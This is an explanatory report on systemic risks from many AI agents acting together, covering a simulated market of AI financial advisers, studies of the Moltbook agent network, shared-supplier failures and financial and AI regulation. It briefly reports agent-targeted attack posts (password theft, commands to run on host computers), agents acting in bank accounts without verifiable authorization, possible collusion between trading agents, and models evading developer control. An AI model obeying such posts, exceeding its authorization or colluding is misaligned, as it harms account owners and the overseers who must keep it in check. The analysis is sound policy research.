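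AI agents that never copy one another can still make the same mistake if they learned it from the same data. Low rates of herding therefore don't rule out correlated errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a test of herding originally run on finance professionals. The models relied on their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals.

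### A simulated market of AI financial advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage clients' investments to test whether shared models would cause market-wide sell-offs. The agents invest in 20 large American companies, and the simulation uses real share returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after losing 15%. The agents' trades move prices, which can trigger more sales.

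The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how similar the agents are. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and earlier research suggested that about half of the variation in a model's trading behavior is common to all models. Kohli also assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views reflects the individual client. Together, these figures imply an average correlation of about 0.49 between two clients' views, so millions of clients would amount to about 2.0 independent investors. Even with perfect diversity among providers, that number would rise only to 3.5.

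Greater concentration among providers did not make market-wide sell-offs worse, although one would expect such similar agents to cause them. The agents' views mostly moved money between companies' shares, so many clients crowded into the same shares but stayed in the market. Sell-offs came from the automatic risk rules, which responded to the same volatility at the same moment. The correlation that matters in the formula is between decisions to sell, and a shared opinion about which company is best does not necessarily produce it.

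Kohli found that the worst falls caused by agents' trading were larger when agents managed more of the market and when they acted faster. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, their trading caused a fall of more than 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, and more than 2.2% when they managed 15%. This cutoff for the worst 1% was also about one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month.

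Sharing a model became dangerous when the model was wrong. Kohli gave the agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. When only the provider with 80% of clients received this information, prices fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when only one of ten equal providers received it. When every provider received it, how clients were divided among providers made almost no difference.

The remedies that worked changed the agents' trading rules rather than their models, as these results from Kohli show for agents managing 5% of the market:

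| Change | Effect on the size of severe sell-offs |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable effect |
| Random noise added to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limits on agents' total trading when it surges | 27–59% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, trading limits and varied settings together | 63% smaller |

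The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing a tenth of the market, the remedy reduced the extra fall the agents caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5. In the replay of the 2008 crisis, the agents did not make the final fall worse, because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point.

These results come from one simulation by one researcher, and Kohli points out that large-scale data on real trading by such agents do not yet exist. The model also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' trades and either cushion a fall or profit from it. The finding that shared models do not cause market-wide sell-offs depends on the models' recommendations being mostly about which shares to prefer. If a widely used model told everyone to sell everything, the false-information test would be the better guide.

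### Agents on a network of their own

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, the agents were discussing governance and trade, and some had founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a society with norms and an economy, but they identified both by keyword search, which can show that agents wrote about trade but not that they traded.

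The structure of the conversations suggests that the agents engaged little with each other. Of the pairs that interacted, only 4.1% did so in both directions, and nearly 89% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment. About 14% of the agents showed signs of coordinated control. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, studied eight months of activity by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook. As on human forums, a few posts attracted most of the discussion, and interest in a post faded at roughly the rate seen among people on Twitter. Unlike on Reddit, upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by votes, so the similarities to human forums may result as much from the site's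 design as from the agents.

The number of independent participants is also unclear. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each.

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security analysis of 228,684 posts, used an AI classifier that labelled 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The company warns that its "manipulative" category, by far the largest of the three, may be too broad. The explicitly malicious posts, which a security expert also reviewed, made up 1.48% and included attempts to steal passwords and instructions to run commands on an agent's host computer.

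These figures measure exposure, not harm, because 10a Labs did not establish how many agents obeyed. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant, but an agent can agree in a comment without doing anything. They also found 572 pieces of text that looked like access keys for online services. Exposing a genuine key would be a security breach, but matching a pattern does not prove that a key worked or that anyone used it. Many of the attacks are also ordinary misuse, since people configure the agents and can post through their accounts.

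The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, mentions "recent incidents" that illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and groups of them. The summary does not name the incidents, so readers cannot tell from it whether interaction between agents caused any loss.

### When most agents depend on one supplier

Suppose that most companies' agents run on one provider's model, and a faulty update makes them all reject valid payments on the same morning. Each company could have coped if only its own agent had failed, but the agents of its suppliers, customers and banks fail at the same time. No single company using the model could have prevented much of the aggregate harm by switching to another model. The case still fails the one-actor test, because the provider could have prevented nearly all of the harm by testing the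 update properly or releasing it to a few customers first.

The result changes if the question is why so many companies depended on one supplier. Each may have chosen the best model available, and one customer's departure would barely reduce the danger. The supplier could reduce it by turning customers away, but competition discourages that. Such dependence is already plausible for consumer chatbots, where the leading provider has an 80.5% share, but less so for businesses. The largest provider received 40% of companies' spending on access to models, according to figures Kohli cites for December 2025.

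If several suppliers' models had learned the same flaw from similar data, one careful supplier could protect its own customers, but the other suppliers' models would still fail together. The one-actor test can therefore classify two equally damaging failures differently, depending on whether the flaw began with one supplier or was common to them all.

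## Whether these ideas call for different rules

A regulator would want to prevent both kinds of shared failure, however the one-actor test classifies them. The practical question is whether thinking about structure, accumulation or interacting agents leads to different rules. A rule counts as distinctive here if someone who accepts one of these ideas would recommend it but someone worried only about misuse and accidents would not.

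The comparison works only if "accident" means one AI system misbehaving. If a crash caused by thousands of properly working agents also counts as an accident, no measure can be specific to structural harms, but only because "accident" then covers every unwanted outcome.

### What the sources advise

Zwetsloot and Dafoe want a wider range of people to work on AI policy. People who worry about misuse look to experts in fields such as biotechnology, and those who worry about accidents look to engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would add social scientists and historians, who study how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them.

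Zwetsloot and Dafoe also want more work on collective norms and institutions. A norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, a way to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can provide these if regulators have enough money and skill. No comparable authority exists between countries, though they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where states succeeded, at least for a while.

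The advice about experts concerns who writes the rules, not what they contain. Collective norms are only partly distinctive, because states that fear misuse also sign treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead have in mind norms for well-meaning governments and companies that would hold back if they could trust their rivals to do the same.

Kasirzadeh recommends different oversight for each of her two types of risk. For decisive risk, where the danger comes from one extremely powerful system, she favors central oversight. For accumulative risk, she favors linking monitors across sectors, because disruption spreads from one sector to another. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, building infrastructure such as agent identifiers, settling who is liable when several agents cause harm together, and making society more resilient.

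Who should act in a given case depends on how much governance the agents share, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. If one organization runs all the agents, it can set their permissions, monitor them and change the whole system. If several organizations' agents meet on a platform with common rules, each organization controls only its own agents and relies on those rules for the rest. The open internet has no central authority, so an organization has to distrust unknown agents by default, and any better protection depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify who could act on each risk and describe the gap where nobody can.

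Interaction between agents is therefore not enough to justify collective rules. An insurer's claims agents might fail together in a way that none would alone, but the insurer could still repair or shut down the whole system. Most businesses seem to be in roughly this position. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connected their agents and most limited customer-facing agents to narrow tasks. Consumers are less cautious because they can give an agent broad freedom without asking a compliance department.

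### Testing, identification and liability

Testing a model before release helps whether the danger is a criminal user, a faulty model or a large population of agents. The aggregate view adds a reason to test widely used models more thoroughly, since a mistake in one is repeated wherever it is used. *Agents of change*, a speech by Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mentions the faulty CrowdStrike software update that caused widespread disruption in 2024. Concern about accidents is reason enough to want the supplier to test such an update properly, even without a theory of structural harm.

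Testing one model at a time can't detect the harm that agents cause together when each behaves acceptably, such as when many happen to sell their shares on the same day. Hammond and colleagues propose group tests to find this kind of problem, so their proposal differs from ordinary model testing.

Agent identification is also useful to everyone. Police need it to trace fraudsters, and companies need it to find which agent malfunctioned. Banks already have trouble identifying agents. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorization.

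The different concerns call for different records. Investigators only need to know who owns an agent to catch a fraudster, but a regulator estimating how many agents might fail together would also need to know which model each one runs on and who supplies it. An identification scheme designed only to stop fraud could easily leave out those details.

Liability is the traditional remedy for both misuse and accidents, but it can also address structural causes of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a liability rule known to a whole industry changes the incentives of every firm in it. If all makers of self-driving cars expect to pay for crashes, a team that keeps its cars' emergency braking system enabled is at less of a competitive disadvantage.

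Liability is harder to apply when many agents contribute to one loss. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behavior appears only in the system as a whole. Courts have sometimes assigned liability without identifying a single responsible party. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff could not show which company had made the drug that injured her before birth, and California's Supreme Court allowed damages to be divided by market share. A similar rule could divide the cost of a market crash among the firms whose agents sold. But unlike selling a defective drug, each agent's sale might have been lawful and prudent, so a court would first have to decide what the firms did wrong.

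### Suppliers, stress tests and halts

A bank that keeps a second AI supplier in reserve is taking an ordinary precaution against accidents. A government has a different reason to want a variety of suppliers across the economy, because each company's dependence on one supplier may be acceptable while their combined dependence is dangerous. Someone worried mainly about misuse might prefer fewer suppliers, since governments can supervise three more easily than thirty. Supplier diversity is therefore one of the measures more specific to structural harm, though it is not clearly among the more effective ones. In Kohli's simulation, diversity helped only when one provider's model was wrong.

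The case for system-wide stress tests is stronger. In an ordinary stress test, a bank works out whether it could survive a shock such as a fall in house prices. A system-wide test also includes how other firms would react, and how the bank would react to them. Vredenburgh argues that accumulative risk makes this kind of testing important because accidents may give no useful warning. Before the financial crisis, lending between banks hid the growing fragility, so nothing prompted stricter regulation in time. If a government waits for a serious accident before acting, the first one may come after the tipping point.

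Vredenburgh also objects to waiting on moral grounds. A regulator that deliberately kept safety rules loose, hoping an accident would win support for a ban, would be using the victims as a means to protect everyone else.

The Bank of England already runs multi-round simulations in which financial firms respond to each other's actions. According to Breeden, it is now running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden suggests that these experiments could also be used to study remedies, including whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

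Another remedy on her list is a market-wide halt, similar to existing circuit breakers, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. News coverage described this as a measure under consideration, but in the speech she raised it only as a question to explore through the simulations. A halt stops agents that are working properly along with those that are not, so the case for it rests mostly on their combined effect. Kohli's results on trading limits give it some indirect support. One weakness is that anyone who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins, and fast agents would be best placed to do so.

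### One deployment or all of them

The precautionary principle, which many people associate with European regulation, also applies differently depending on whether AI systems are considered individually or together. Roughly, the principle rules out policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that it leads to conflicting recommendations about AI because it does not specify how many decisions to consider together.

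Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A thousand companies each apply to deploy a system that adds an independent 0.01% chance. Every application is far below the limit, so the regulator approves them all, and the combined chance of catastrophe reaches about 9.5%. If the regulator had considered the thousand applications as one decision, it would have refused them.

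Accumulative risk makes the problem worse, because a single deployment may have no chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. The threshold is probably also vague, so even a regulator who suspected it was close could not identify the deployment that would cross it.

Vredenburgh writes that for a single choice the principle is likely to require deployment, because the benefit is large and the added risk tiny. That seems too strong, since the principle as she states it only rules options out. The reason to deploy would come from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But the conflict remains, because the same rule allows each deployment on its own and forbids all of them together. A regulator cannot avoid the conflict by choosing an option that is advisable on both views, because there is none.

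She expects culture and politics to decide which view prevails, and she is pessimistic because politicians have focused on the near term in dealing with climate change. Yet governments sometimes fix the scope by law. Fishing authorities set a total catch and divide it into quotas, so they don't have to judge whether one more boat would do harm. A financial regulator could similarly limit the share of a market that AI agents manage, since the worst falls in Kohli's simulation grew as that share rose. It is much harder to see what a quota would measure for disinformation or lost trust.

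### Rules for one institution at a time

International financial guidance mostly takes the narrower view. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation in June, lists twelve practices for financial institutions. The Board coordinates national financial authorities, but the practices are voluntary options, not an international standard. They cover topics such as directors' duties, data quality, human oversight and cyber risk. The twelfth practice is to manage risks from outside AI suppliers, including dependence on too few of them. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reports that the October version also has twelve practices.

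The Board reasons that responsible adoption by institutions reduces the risk to the financial system. This is sound for hacked or badly tested systems, but it can fail when individually sensible decisions together produce a bad result. A fund that reduces its holdings when prices become volatile is managing its own risk responsibly, but in Kohli's simulation rules of that kind caused the sell-offs. The advice on suppliers has the same limit, because a bank can plan for losing its own provider but has little control over how many other banks use the same one.

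Barr's warning about bank runs shows the gap more clearly. He said agents might notice signs of strain at a bank, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. A Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), lists the safeguards he called for: checks that a customer has consented to each specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values.

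Consent checks would stop an agent from moving money against its owner's wishes, but they would not prevent a bank run, since every customer may want the transfer. Technical limits might help if they slowed withdrawals across all banks, though a bank that adopted them alone would annoy its customers. Deposit insurance is the older, structural remedy. It gives insured customers less reason to join a run, but it does not address agents that move deposits for a slightly higher interest rate.

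The Bank of England pays more attention to combined effects in its November report. It warns that common technologies and providers are deepening AI-related connections across the financial system, so several weaknesses may cause trouble at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen if many agents respond to similar information. These warnings concern the future more than current markets. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and Barr said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

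### Laws for one developer at a time

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States also place their duties on individual companies. The EU AI Act has its own definition of "systemic risk." The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and able to spread widely through the chain of companies that use a model. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to things such as public health, safety or society as a whole.

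Providers of such models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The definition is broad enough to include some cascades, and the Act's introductory text mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. But the risk has to come from highly capable models, so simple pricing programs that raise petrol prices would not count, however many towns they affected. Ten providers could also each assess their own model thoroughly without any of them assessing what the models do together.

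California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

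These are all forms of misuse or accident. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up through many small events. The list also excludes a market crash caused by agents trading lawfully on their owners' instructions, even if the losses far exceed $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident.

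The reports could still help with aggregate risks. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, which might show the same fault at several companies. But none of the three laws makes a developer responsible for the combined effect of its own and its competitors' models, and companies that deploy agents have few duties under the provisions described here.

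### Excuses, thresholds and existing law

A clear advantage of rules aimed at single companies is that somebody has to answer for breaking them. Without such rules, a firm can claim that a problem is structural and put off acting until all its rivals agree. In the shared-supplier case, for example, the lack of an industry-wide rule would not excuse a careless provider. Reid and colleagues likewise hold that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, even when the failure involves many agents. Collective rules should therefore supplement individual duties. A firm that sincerely believes it cannot act alone should usually welcome a well-designed rule that binds its competitors too.

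Measurement is a more serious difficulty for Kasirzadeh's proposal. Her monitors could watch several sectors and share their findings, but without a known threshold they would not know which readings should cause alarm. Stress tests partly avoid this problem because they can show whether a system copes with the same shock better or worse than it did last year. Vredenburgh acknowledges that researchers still have to develop such tests for social systems. A tester can count a bank's capital and cash reserves but has no equivalent measure for public trust.

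Some protective rules can be set without knowing exactly when a system would fail. US stock exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, a rule that didn't require proof that markets would collapse at 8%. Breeden also asks whether banks need systems that would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian program launched in 2022. These systems would help after an attack, a faulty update or a cascade, so they are not specific to the theory of accumulative risk and would be useful even if it is wrong.

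The claim that existing law is sufficient has become harder to defend in finance. In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, citing its tests of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By June, Breeden was saying that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) notes that officials had previously insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

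Competition law mainly prohibits rivals from agreeing or coordinating with one another, which leaves a gap when programs separately learn to match every price cut, since they may keep prices high without any agreement. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports a similar concern about financial markets, where Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warns that autonomous trading agents could collude.

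Financial regulators are better prepared than most. They already have stress tests, circuit breakers and deposit insurance, which governments introduced after crashes and bank runs that few people had wanted. These tools differ from rules aimed at misuse and accidents, but they are not new, and regulators may only need to adapt them to traders that are faster and more alike. Open-source maintainers have no comparable authority monitoring the combined load on their projects.
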